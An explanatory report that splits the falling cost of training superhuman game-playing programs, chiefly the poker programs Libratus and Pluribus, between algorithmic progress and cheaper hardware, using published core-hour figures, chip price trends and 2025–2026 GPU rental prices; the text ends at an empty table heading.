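# Why superhuman game-playing AI got cheaper: algorithms or hardware prices

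## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Computer programs now beat the best human players at chess, Go, poker and several other games, and some recent ones cost a hundred to a thousand times less to train than programs built a few years earlier. Training costs can fall because newer chips do more computing per dollar or because designers find training methods that need less computing. Most large reductions combine the two. The arithmetic for separating them is simple, but it requires care about what each cost figure includes.

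Poker is a stark example of the fall in cost. In January 2017 the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading specialists over 20 days, and won. Its developers, Brown and Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *Libratus* (2017) that the whole project used about 25 million hours of processor time, most of it on a supercomputer in Pittsburgh. By July 2019 the same two researchers, now working with Facebook, had built Pluribus, which beat professionals at the six-player game. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) reports that training took eight days on a single server and used about $144 worth of computing.

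When Facebook AI (2019) announced Pluribus, it attributed the lower cost to "algorithmic improvements". This is the builders' own account, and it gives no figure for how much cheaper computing had become in the meantime.

### What training is, and how to measure it

Training is the computation that produces a program's strategy before the program plays an opponent. In poker, the strategy amounts to a very large table of how often to fold, call or raise in each kind of situation. Libratus and Pluribus both filled in that table by self-play, improving by playing against copies of themselves without using records of human games.

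The program starts by acting at random. After each simulated hand, it goes back over one player's decisions and works out what each alternative would have earned. It can do this because the other players are copies of itself, so it can compute their replies. Suppose that in some spot it calls and folds equally often, and that calling earns $60 on average while folding loses $20. The mixture then earns $20 on average. Calling beats that by $40 and folding falls short by $40, so the program adds 40 to a running score for calling and subtracts 40 from the score for folding. The next time, it calls more often. Over an enormous number of simulated hands, this process produces a strong strategy.

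The training bill is the cost of all that repetition, so removing wasted repetitions lowers it. Brown and Sandholm (2017) had Libratus usually skip actions that had already scored very badly. This change to the algorithm made training about three times as fast without relying on better hardware.

"Superhuman" is a looser word. Facebook AI uses it for a program that beats human opponents, including elite professionals, in the long run. Luck matters so much in poker that top professionals commonly lose money over 10,000 hands. The Pluribus team therefore subtracted a statistical estimate of luck from the winnings, which gives a significant result with about a tenth as many hands. Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. A program with no edge would do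 at least that well about 2.8% of the time. The corresponding probability was 1.4% for a second match, in which five copies of Pluribus played one human, and 0.02% for Libratus. Both programs pass the usual test, which is to beat top specialists in a match long enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but the evidence for Libratus is stronger.

The poker developers counted their computing in core hours. A modern processor contains several cores, each able to run its own stream of instructions, and a core hour is one core running for one hour. Running Pluribus's 64-core server 24 hours a day for 8 days comes to 12,288 core hours, close to the 12,400 in Brown and Sandholm's paper. Programs built on neural networks, such as those for Go, train largely on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of arithmetic operations at once. Their developers count GPU hours, and a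 GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour.

GPU hours and core hours don't measure a fixed amount of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, estimates that Nvidia's recent GB300 chip has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016. Comparing the GPU hours of two programs, one run on each chip, would attribute to the algorithm a reduction that came from the faster chip. Core hours have the same problem to a lesser degree. The safest measure is the number of arithmetic operations, where the developers have published it.

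### Dividing a fall in cost

The starting point is an identity:

training cost = computing used × price of compute

The $144 for Pluribus comes from 12,400 core hours at about 1.2 cents each. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same relation in two steps. Hardware price performance converts dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency converts operations into performance. Working backwards from a fixed level of performance gives the cost of reaching it in a given year.

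Now take an old program and a new one. Write C for training cost, Q for the quantity of computing and P for its price, with 1 for the old program and 2 for the new. Dividing one bill by the other gives

C₁/C₂ = (Q₁/Q₂) × (P₁/P₂)

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(C₁/C₂) = ln(Q₁/Q₂) + ln(P₁/P₂)

The hardware share of the fall is then ln(P₁/P₂) divided by ln(C₁/C₂). The algorithmic share is whatever remains.

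In a hypothetical example, an old program needed a million core hours at 10 cents each, and a new one of equal strength needs 20,000 core hours at 5 cents each.

| | Old | New | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per core hour | $0.10 | $0.05 | 2 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Core hours | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 50 | 3.91 | 85% |
| Training cost | $100,000 | $1,000 | 100 | 4.61 | 100% |

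The total saving is $99,000, but the dollar amount credited to cheaper hardware depends on which change is counted first. If the price is halved first, cheaper hardware saves $50,000; if the core hours are cut first, it saves only $1,000. Measured in logarithms, hardware's share is 15% in either order. This calculation assumes that the better method saves the same proportion of computing on old machines as on new ones, an assumption tested by running old chess programs on modern hardware.

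The percentage of a fall in cost attributed to hardware depends on the size of the total fall. A halving of the price of compute makes up 30% of a tenfold fall in cost, 15% of a hundredfold fall and 10% of a thousandfold fall. The percentage therefore means little unless the factors are given with it. It can even be negative, if compute became more expensive while the total cost fell.

Image recognition is a real case where the two factors can be checked against the total. Pilz and colleagues cite a fall in the cost of training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200. They also report that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, or a factor of 4 over the period, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for this task every nine months, or a factor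 of about 40. The product is 160, which is decent agreement for estimates from separate sources. Hardware therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the fall, measured on a logarithmic scale.

A small error in the hardware figure can noticeably change the split between algorithms and hardware. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division to the cost of running language models. Among models that anyone can download, the price of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science fell 4.6-fold a year. The paper divides this by 1.43 for hardware, which corresponds to prices falling 30% a year, and gets 3.2 for algorithms. But the title of the source it cites for the hardware trend describes performance per dollar *improving* by around 30% a year, which is a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 raises the algorithmic factor to 3.5 and lowers the hardware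 share from 23% to 17%.

### When the division is clean

The formula gives a meaningful answer only if the two programs do the same task at the same strength and their bills cover the same items. The poker programs meet each of these conditions only loosely.

Libratus faced one opponent and Pluribus faced five. Facebook AI says the earlier techniques could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much computing. If that is right, the cheaper program did the harder job, and a direct comparison understates the gain from algorithms. But Pluribus also had a looser goal. A two-player game of this kind has a strategy that cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, and Libratus tried to approximate it. No strategy has that guarantee with six players, and the Pluribus team aimed only to beat professionals in practice.

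It is hard to establish that two programs are equally strong, since a "superhuman" program may beat the best humans narrowly or by a wide margin. Libratus and Pluribus played different games against different opponents, so their winning margins can't be used to tell which was stronger. Pluribus's strength was also partly a design choice. Brown and Sandholm note that more memory and computing would have made it better, and that they limited its size so that it could play on an ordinary server. The measured fall in price can depend heavily on which level of performance is held fixed. In the language-model data of Gundlach and colleagues, the price of the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest band fell 1.7-fold.

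The comparison also depends on what each total includes. About 13 million of Libratus's 25 million core hours went on exploratory experiments and evaluation, whereas Pluribus's 12,400 cover only the run that produced its basic strategy. Leaving out the experiments and evaluation roughly halves Libratus's total. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) gives a different total for Libratus, around 15 million core hours. Training cost usually excludes salaries and the computing a program uses during play, and the comparison must exclude them for both programs. The prices must be comparable too. Pluribus's $144 is based on spot rates, the discounted prices at which cloud companies sell spare capacity, while Libratus ran on a research allocation at a supercomputing centre, so any dollar figure for it depends on the rate chosen.

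### Why forecasters care about the split

A forecaster who knows that a cost fell a hundredfold wants to know whether it will do so again, and how soon. If cheaper hardware caused the fall, the trend in hardware prices is a fair guide. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the AI chip performance a dollar buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. At that pace, a hundredfold gain takes between eleven and twelve years. The growth was uneven, with little until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as a new generation of chips took over, but it is still more regular than progress in algorithms.

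In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the progress of 113 algorithm families, each a set of methods for solving one problem. Around half had barely improved since their discovery, while 14% had improved so much that hardware progress looked trivial by comparison. Progress came as "large, but infrequent improvements". They studied only methods that guarantee an exact answer and set chess ratings aside as not strictly comparable, so their figures do not apply directly to game-playing programs, though the pattern of long pauses and sudden improvements may.

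Language models provide similar evidence. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency by 2023, measured against an older type of neural network. The move to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data for another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain. The exact percentage deserves little weight because it was extrapolated from very small models, of at most 29 million parameters, but it is easier to believe that a couple of changes account for most of the gain.

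Better chips have to be manufactured and bought, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers can use a better training method in their next run on machines they already own, and then need less hardware for the same capability. This makes it harder for a government to detect dangerous projects by the amount of computing they use, because the amount worth watching for keeps shrinking. The paper adds that research on algorithms is intellectual labour that AI may automate relatively early, so the part of the fall in cost that comes from algorithms could speed up in a way that chip factories could not easily match.

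How widely such gains spread is debatable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in experiments that the Transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the older network to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Such an improvement favours whoever already has the most machines, and someone with a single server may benefit little.

This uncertainty carries over to forecasts that depend on the split. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI speeding up its own development, gives half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress to the 3.2-fold yearly gain from *The Price of Progress*. The 90% interval for that gain is 1.5 to 6.75. Over five years, the low end compounds to a factor of about 8 and the high end to about 14,000.

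## How fast the price of computing has fallen

Over the long run, the price of a given computing speed in AI chips has halved about every two and a half years. Over the two or three years that may separate one game-playing program from the next, the change in price is much less certain. It depends on whether the developers buy or rent chips, how scarce chips are, and what kind of arithmetic the program does.

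### Buying and renting

Most long-run estimates divide a chip's speed by its purchase price to get floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) per dollar. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. The cost of an hour's computing also depends on how long the chip stays in use. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 buyers paid about $26,000 for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. That comes to 74 cents an hour over four years of continuous running, or twice as much per useful hour if the chip is idle half the time.

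Purchase prices also don't cover the full cost of computing. The figures in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) exclude electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Electricity adds fairly little. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, which adds about 10 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Estimates also differ in whether they include the rest of the server. For an older estimate, Epoch AI divided the price of a whole eight-chip server by eight, while its newest one counts only the chip or the module that carries it.

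A renter pays for all of this, plus the owner's profit, in one hourly rate. On-demand customers rent a machine when they want it, at a posted price. Spot customers pay a price that changes with demand, and the provider can usually take the machine back. The $144 figure for Pluribus is based on spot prices. Large customers sign contracts for months or years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that most GPUs are rented on contracts of at least six months, at negotiated prices that seldom become public. Providers rarely change their on-demand prices, so a posted rate can stay the same even when every machine offered at that rate is taken.

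IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s renting for between $1.38 an hour on small clouds and marketplaces and $12.29 an hour on demand from the largest cloud companies. The top rate is nearly 9 times the bottom one, and at the long-run trend, prices take almost eight years to fall that much. Pricing an old program at the top rate and a new one at the bottom rate would therefore overstate hardware progress by almost eight years.

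### The main estimates

In 2017 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, checked whether computing was still getting cheaper at its old pace. Grace (2017) tentatively concluded that a tenfold fall in price, which had taken about four years over the previous couple of decades, was now taking more like twelve. Grace called the available data "a real mess", with conflicting figures for the same hardware. AI Impacts' *Recent Trend in the Cost of Computing* (2017) gives the evidence. GPU launch prices and theoretical speeds pointed to a tenfold fall every 10 to 16 years. Results from Passmark, a site that collects benchmark scores and prices, showed performance per dollar doubling every 3.7 years between 2011 and early 2017.

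A larger follow-up, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), used 38,138 price points for 352 GPUs. It separated launch prices from the prices shops and resellers later charged for the same chips. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the price per FLOPS fell at a rate of tenfold every 12.5 years based on launch prices, and tenfold every 17 years based on later selling prices. Part of the gap comes from different start dates. AI Impacts preferred the slower figure because it was closer to what people paid.

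In 2022, Epoch AI found a much faster rate among 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew tenfold in about eight years. The choice of chips explains some of the disagreement. AI Impacts tracked the lowest price per unit of speed at each date, while Epoch AI fitted a trend line to all 470 GPUs. When Epoch AI kept only the best-value chip of each month, the doubling time rose to 2.95 years, or tenfold in just under ten years, which is not far from the AI Impacts result for launch prices.

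Whether progress has slowed depends on the baseline. A tenfold fall in twelve years is slow compared with the four years that Grace reported for the preceding decades. But Epoch AI cites an AI Impacts estimate for ordinary processors (CPUs) of tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, which its own GPU figure almost matches. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, allowed for new types of chip and cloud computing, and concluded that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, slowing only since the mid-2010s.

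Epoch AI's newest estimates of growth in computing performance per dollar are at least as high as its 2022 estimate. It now puts the doubling time at roughly 2.5 years since the early 2010s and finds that Nvidia's latest chips continue the trend. For the period since 2023, it estimates growth of 49% a year, which means a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3. Epoch AI weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so this estimate reflects purchases as well as what was on offer. The estimate is also adjusted for inflation; without that adjustment, growth was 45%. Because it covers only twelve quarters and one big change of chip generation, the 2.5-year doubling time is safer for longer comparisons.

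*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examines 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025. Speed per dollar grew 41% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31% a year in 32-bit, doubling about every 2.0 and 2.5 years respectively. The price analysis excludes roughly a third of the chips because the researchers could not find reliable launch prices for them. Nvidia usually announces no prices for its top models, and large buyers negotiate their own.

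These recent trends concern GPUs, but the poker programs ran on CPUs. Evidence on CPU prices for those years is scarcer. AI Impacts recorded prices for an Amazon cloud server, the c4.8xlarge. With a three-year prepaid commitment, it cost $1.17 an hour around April 2015 and $0.621 in October 2017. At that rate, the price halves about every 2.7 years, close to the GPU trend. But customers rented the same model of machine at both dates, so the saving came from Amazon's pricing, not a faster chip.

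### Cheaper operations, shorter numbers and specialised chips

"Hardware progress" covers three gains, and some programs can use only one of them. The most widely useful is more operations of the same kind per dollar, such as more 32-bit multiplications. Epoch AI estimates that the raw number of operations a GPU performs per second has grown by around 20% a year, and attributes further gains to shorter numbers and specialised circuits.

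Chips compute faster when they store each number in fewer bits. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. The numbers become less precise, but neural networks tolerate that well. Epoch AI notes that the common formats in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. By this rule, going from 32 bits to 4 gives a one-time speedup of about 8 times.

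Specialised chips give up flexibility to do one kind of work faster. For neural networks, that work is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Each of the Tensor Cores that Nvidia introduced in 2017 did 64 of each per cycle, enough to multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third. Google's TPUs are also designed for matrix multiplication. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, the TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia's newer GB300 delivered 2.3 times that of the H100. Part of the TPU's lead arises because Epoch AI priced Google's chips at what Google paid its manufacturing partners, but priced Nvidia's at a selling price that includes Nvidia's profit. The advantage would be smaller for someone renting a TPU from Google.

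AI Impacts' estimates of how fast prices fell vary widely with the type of operation. The group estimated that prices fell tenfold every 17 years for 32-bit operations, every 10 years for 16-bit operations, and every 5 years for the 16-bit multiply-and-add operations that Tensor Cores perform. At those rates, prices would fall by factors of about 2, 3 and 10 over five years. The fastest rate is also the least certain. Epoch AI objected that it came from only nine data points, and AI Impacts itself suspected that it reflected a one-off catch-up, as designers gave more of each chip's area to 16-bit work.

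The choice of start date can exaggerate the trend in the same way. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's H100 from 2022 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 from 2016. That would be a doubling every year and a half, far faster than Epoch's long-run figure. But the P100 came out one year before the first Tensor Cores, so the comparison includes the full jump in performance they brought.

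A program like Libratus could have used very little of this. Each simulated hand touches a few entries scattered across an enormous strategy table, and there are no large matrices for a Tensor Core or a TPU to multiply. The program spends much of its time fetching data, which faster arithmetic doesn't speed up. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a GPU can move data to and from its main memory, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar improved by only about 5 to 8% a year.

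Shorter numbers would cause a different problem. In the standard 16-bit format, 2,048 plus 1 is still 2,048, because the next number the format can represent is 2,050. A running score that reached 2,048 would therefore stay there if the program kept adding 1, however many hands it simulated. Designers can avoid this by rescaling the scores or keeping the totals in a longer format, but both require changing the program.

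For an old program of this type, the right hardware term is the price of the computing it can use. If its successor is a neural network that runs on Tensor Cores, the extra saving required both the new chip and the redesign, so using the Tensor Core trend as the hardware term would attribute that saving to the chip alone. This is less of a problem for programs that were neural networks from the start, such as those for Go, because most of their work is matrix multiplication.

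### Rents in 2025 and 2026

Chip rental prices fell for most of 2025. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* reports that Amazon cut its H100 price by about 44% in June, and that several smaller providers charged less than $3 an hour by late 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, most people in the market expected prices to keep falling because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips did the same work at much lower cost.

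The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise partly to a surge in demand for AI agents and for generated images and video. It also cites a jump in memory prices, which made new servers more expensive and led some operators to delay or abandon new installations. On-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU. Some customers renewed their H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier, although the long-run trend would have roughly halved the price over that time.

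This price increase is enough to make the hardware term negative. Suppose a developer trained a program in October 2025 with 1,000 H100 hours, and a rival matched it in March 2026 with 100 hours. At the contract rates, the first program cost $1,700 and the second $235, a 7.2-fold fall.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per H100 hour | $1.70 | $2.35 | 0.72 | −0.32 | −16% |
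| H100 hours | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.30 | 116% |
| Training cost | $1,700 | $235 | 7.2 | 1.98 | 100% |

The algorithm accounts for more than the whole reduction, because it also had to make up for dearer computing.

The rent of a Blackwell B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, according to the investor Tunguz, who cited the Ornn Compute Price Index. Its premium over the previous generation grew from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour, so part of the gain from moving to the newer chip went to its owners.

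Rental prices were still high in the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed H100 rentals were priced at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, against a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the estimated B200 rent at $9.52 by the end of November. These indexes use different methods, so the exact rise since spring is uncertain, but none points to a return to 2025 rents.

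The purchase price of computing moved in the opposite direction for part of this period. Epoch AI calculates that chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, yet the rental market for H100s was already tightening by late 2025. The two can differ because buyers pay for several years of use, while rents depend on what a chip can earn this month. Similarly, when cryptocurrency miners bought up GPUs in 2017, AI Impacts saw the price of a given speed rise for a while.

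### How long a 500-fold fall would take

Over longer periods, shortages matter less relative to the trend. If the price of compute halves every T years, it falls by a factor of 2^(n/T) in n years. The table applies this formula to the main estimates, assuming each rate continues unchanged. The last column shows how long cheaper hardware alone would take to cut a training bill 500-fold.

| Measure | Period of data | Halving time (years) | Fall in 2 years | Fall in 5 years | Fall in 10 years | Years to a 500-fold fall |
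|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, Nvidia (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 9.2 | 1.2× | 1.5× | 2.1× | 83 |
| 32-bit operations (AI Impacts) | 2011–2020 | 5.1 | 1.3× | 2.0× | 3.9× | 46 |
| AI chips, long run (Epoch AI) | Early 2010s–2026 | 2.5 | 1.7× | 4.0× | 16× | 22 |
| 16-bit operations, Nvidia (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 2.0 | 2.0× | 5.5× | 31× | 18 |
| AI chips, weighted by spending (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 2.2× | 7.3× | 54× | 16 |
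| 16-bit multiply-and-add (AI Impacts) | 2015–2020 | 1.5 | 2.5× | 10× | 100× | 13 |

The two-year column is the least reliable because prices fall in steps. AI Impacts found that the lowest launch price per unit of 32-bit computing speed did not fall between 2017 and early 2020, the period when Pluribus succeeded Libratus. At the trend rate, the price would have halved about once between the two programs, but a developer buying GPUs for 32-bit arithmetic might have seen no drop.

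A 500-fold fall in price takes 8.97 halvings, slightly fewer than the nine that give a factor of 512. At one halving every 2.5 years, that is 22.4 years. A 100-fold fall would take almost 17 years and a 1,000-fold fall about 25.

Even 22 years may be an optimistic forecast. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that Nvidia's past rates will continue, since the gains from shorter number formats, specialised circuits and ever larger chips may run out. For hardware alone to make a program 500 times cheaper to train in three years, the price of compute would have had to halve every four months, while the fastest estimate in the table is a halving every eighteen months.

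## What Libratus and Pluribus each cost to train

Libratus took about 480 times as many core hours as Pluribus to compute its blueprint, the strategy a poker program works out in advance for a simplified version of the game. Other published figures for Libratus give ratios of 1,200 or 2,000, because they include work that the Pluribus figure omits. Cheaper hardware explains very little of the fall in training cost, whichever figure is used, because both programs trained on the same supercomputer.

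### Libratus's 25 million core hours

In their 2017 paper, Brown and Sandholm divided Libratus's computing into four parts:

| Work | Core hours |
|---|---|
| Exploratory experiments and evaluation | 13 million |
| Blueprint | 6 million |
| Solving during play | 3 million |
| Self-improvement during the match | 3 million |

The blueprint figure covers simplifying the game and the self-play that followed. In the match, Libratus mostly followed the blueprint for the first two of the four betting rounds. From the third round on, it computed a new, more detailed strategy for the hand in progress.

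Libratus improved itself by repairing its blueprint overnight. As Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, each day it picked three bet sizes that its opponents used often and its blueprint handled poorly, then computed responses to them. This work falls between training and play because it improved the strategy after the match had begun. Pluribus had no equivalent because its strategy stayed fixed, so the fairest comparison is between the two blueprints.

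Libratus ran on Bridges, a supercomputer made up of many servers, or nodes. Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *PSC System Powers Libratus, and More* (2017) lists 800 ordinary nodes with 22,400 cores in total. Running all of those cores at once, 25 million core hours would take 46 days, and the blueprint's 6 million would take 11 days.

Libratus's blueprint and self-improvement calculations ran on 196 nodes with 28 cores each, but used only 14 cores per node. The published core-hour totals almost certainly include the idle cores. If the nodes had run nonstop through the 20-day match, the cores in use would have supplied only 1.3 million core hours, well short of the 3 million reported for self-improvement. Counting all the cores gives 2.6 million, which is much closer.

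A cost estimate should include the idle cores, because a customer who reserves a whole server pays for all of it. But the 6 million figure may be double the work the algorithm needed. Counting only the working cores would cut the blueprint ratio from 480 to about 240.

### Why later reports say 15 million

Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six* repeats Carnegie Mellon University's 2019 figure of 15 million core hours and adds that the computing took two months. Neither source explains why this figure is lower than the developers' own 25 million.

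The lower number is probably outdated. On 12 January 2017, just after the match began, Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon AI Ups the Ante in 20-Day Poker Fest* (2017) gave 15 million as a running total that would keep growing. By the end of the month, the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center was reporting 19 million for calculating the strategy, which equals the experiments and the blueprint combined. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because if both had been finished before the match, the count on 12 January should already have been 19 million. Either way, 15 million is more than the blueprint alone used and less than the whole project used.

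Campus Technology also reports that the researchers' previous program, which played professionals in 2015 but did not beat them, used two to three million core hours. Libratus had already used at least five times as much when its match began. The first program to beat top players at this game therefore needed more computing as well as better algorithms, and the computing required for strong poker play increased before it later fell.

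### Pluribus's $144

Brown and Sandholm's $144 figure for Pluribus works out to 1.16 cents per core hour, or about 75 cents an hour for the whole server. Nobody paid that amount, because Pluribus, like Libratus, trained on Bridges. All of Bridges' ordinary cores together could have supplied those core hours in 33 minutes.

The $144 excludes the cost of training earlier versions of Pluribus. In *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm say they chose the program's possible bet sizes by hand after seeing which sizes those versions preferred, but they don't report how many core hours the earlier versions took to train.

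Kahn's (2019) news report, *A New A.I. Is Running the Table Against Poker Pros*, gives a much larger number for Pluribus, 128,400 core hours. A 64-core server would need 84 days to supply that many, not eight, and at 1.16 cents per core hour they would cost about $1,490. Since Kahn also puts the cost at under $150, the extra digit is almost certainly a misprint.

Pluribus may have passed top human level well before its eight days of training ended. GamesBeat's *Facebook’s AI beats human poker champions* reports that, according to the researchers, it did so within 20 hours. On 64 cores, that is 1,280 core hours, or about $15. But the matches against professionals tested only the finished program, and there is no comparable figure for Libratus, so the $15 can't be used in the ratio.

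### Pricing both programs at one rate

The table uses Pluribus's price of 1.16 cents per core hour for each Libratus figure. The last column gives the hardware share assuming the price of a core hour halved between the two programs.

| What the Libratus figure includes | Core hours | Ratio to Pluribus's 12,400 | Cost at Pluribus's rate | Hardware share if the price had halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
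| Blueprint only | 6 million | 480 | $70,000 | 10% |
| Everything except experiments and evaluation | 12 million | 970 | $139,000 | 9% |
| Press figure | 15 million | 1,200 | $174,000 | 9% |
| Everything | 25 million | 2,000 | $290,000 | 8% |

The ratio of 480 compares the same work, or nearly the same, although Libratus's 6 million core hours include grouping similar hands together and Pluribus's 12,400 may not. The ratio of 2,000 compares the whole Libratus research project with a single Pluribus training run. A fair comparison could include experiments only if it counted them for both systems, and the core hours spent on experiments are public only for Libratus.

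Brown seems to have estimated that Libratus cost about $100,000. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from Summify's *Noam Brown*, an automatic summary of an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. The estimate is at least plausible, since it lies between the $70,000 for the blueprint and the $174,000 for the press figure. It is about 700 times the $144 for Pluribus.

The cost of Bridges itself, which was built with a $17.2 million government award, gives a rough check on the rate. Divided over five years of nonstop use of the machine's 22,400 ordinary cores, the award comes to 1.8 cents per core hour, or about $105,000 for Libratus's blueprint. This includes the cost of graphics processors and storage that the ordinary cores didn't use, so the true figure could be lower. Still, a rate of one or two cents is the right order of magnitude.

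### The hardware share

Pricing both programs at the same rate assumes that none of the difference in their cost comes from hardware prices. That assumption suits these two programs well, though it would be a poor one for programs that ran on different generations of chips.

Pluribus trained on a Bridges node with four 16-core Intel v3 processors and played on an ordinary Bridges node with two 14-core processors of the same generation. Libratus's nodes matched the ordinary one, with 28 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. A core hour therefore represents about the same amount of computation in both projects.

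The one difference in Pluribus's training node was that it could hold 3 terabytes in a single memory, whereas Libratus had to spread its calculation over 196 nodes and pass data between them. But Bridges already had 42 of these large-memory nodes in January 2017, and Pluribus needed less than half a terabyte. The change by 2019 was that the whole calculation fitted on one server.

Market prices may still have fallen between the two programs. Amazon's price for one type of server fell by nearly half in the two and a half years to October 2017, and about the same length of time separates Libratus's match from the announcement of Pluribus. Suppose a core hour cost 2.32 cents in January 2017, twice Pluribus's rate. Libratus's blueprint would then have cost $139,000, and the total fall would be 968-fold:

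hardware share = ln 2 / ln 968 = 0.69 / 6.88 = 10%

Hardware prices would account for half of the fall only if the price of a core hour had also dropped 484-fold. A core hour would then have cost $5.62 in 2017, when Amazon rented out a whole server for about a dollar an hour.

### Computing during play

Pluribus also used less computing power than Libratus during play, so its lower training cost did not come from shifting work from training to play. Libratus used 50 nodes, or 1,400 cores, for each game, while Pluribus used one node with 28 cores.

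The difference per hand may be even larger. Libratus used 3 million core hours of solving over 120,000 hands, or 25 core hours a hand. Pluribus took 20 seconds a hand when playing against copies of itself, which is about 9 core minutes, or roughly 160 times less. Libratus's total probably includes the time its nodes spent waiting for people to decide, which would inflate this ratio somewhat. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center reports that the match occupied about 600 nodes, enough for eight games at once and the 196 nodes used for self-improvement. Three million core hours would keep the game nodes reserved for about 13 hours a day. At 1.16 cents per core hour, Libratus's 120,000 hands cost about $35,000, and 10,000 hands of Pluribus at its self-play speed would have cost $18.

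Libratus needed the computing it did during play to become superhuman. Before the match, its developers tested it against Baby Tartanian8, their own program from 2016 and the strongest at the time. Brown and Sandholm report that the blueprint alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15, so the two programs were about equal. With solving during play switched on, Libratus won by 63, with a margin of error of 28. The 6 million core hours therefore produced a strategy no better than that of an older program that had never beaten top professionals. Even in 2019, Libratus ran on Bridges to play at full strength, according to IJCAI's *Libratus live demonstration*.

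### Two players against six

The ratio of 480 is too low because Pluribus faced four more opponents than Libratus, and each added player multiplies the number of situations that can arise. If Facebook AI is right that even 10,000 times the computing would not have been enough for the older methods, the ratio for six-player poker is above 4.8 million. But that figure shouldn't go into a calculation of training costs, because no experiment supports Facebook AI's claim and the main obstacle was the search during play, not the blueprint.

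The six-player game may also be easier for a program than its size suggests. Brown and Sandholm point out that good players fold most hands early with six at the table, so sound play reaches only a small part of the game. A program can focus its computation on that part and mostly ignore the rest.

Two other differences make the ratio too high instead. Pluribus had the looser goal of beating people in practice, and players in its match started each hand with $10,000, half as much as in Libratus's, while the big blind was $100 in both. Deeper stacks allow more raises, which create more situations to compute. These two effects are probably much smaller than the effect of adding four players, so the differences together are more likely to make the ratio too low than too high, though nobody has measured by how much.

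### How strong each program was

Libratus won 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (written as 147 mbb/game), which is $14.70 a hand when the big blind is $100. Over 120,000 hands, that comes to $1.76 million in chips, close to the $1.78 million quoted in Communications of the ACM. The chips were not real money, and the professionals shared a $200,000 prize fund.

The table lists the matches against people. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors. Libratus's standard error is worked out from its published p-value.

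| Match | Hands | Win rate (mbb/game) | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
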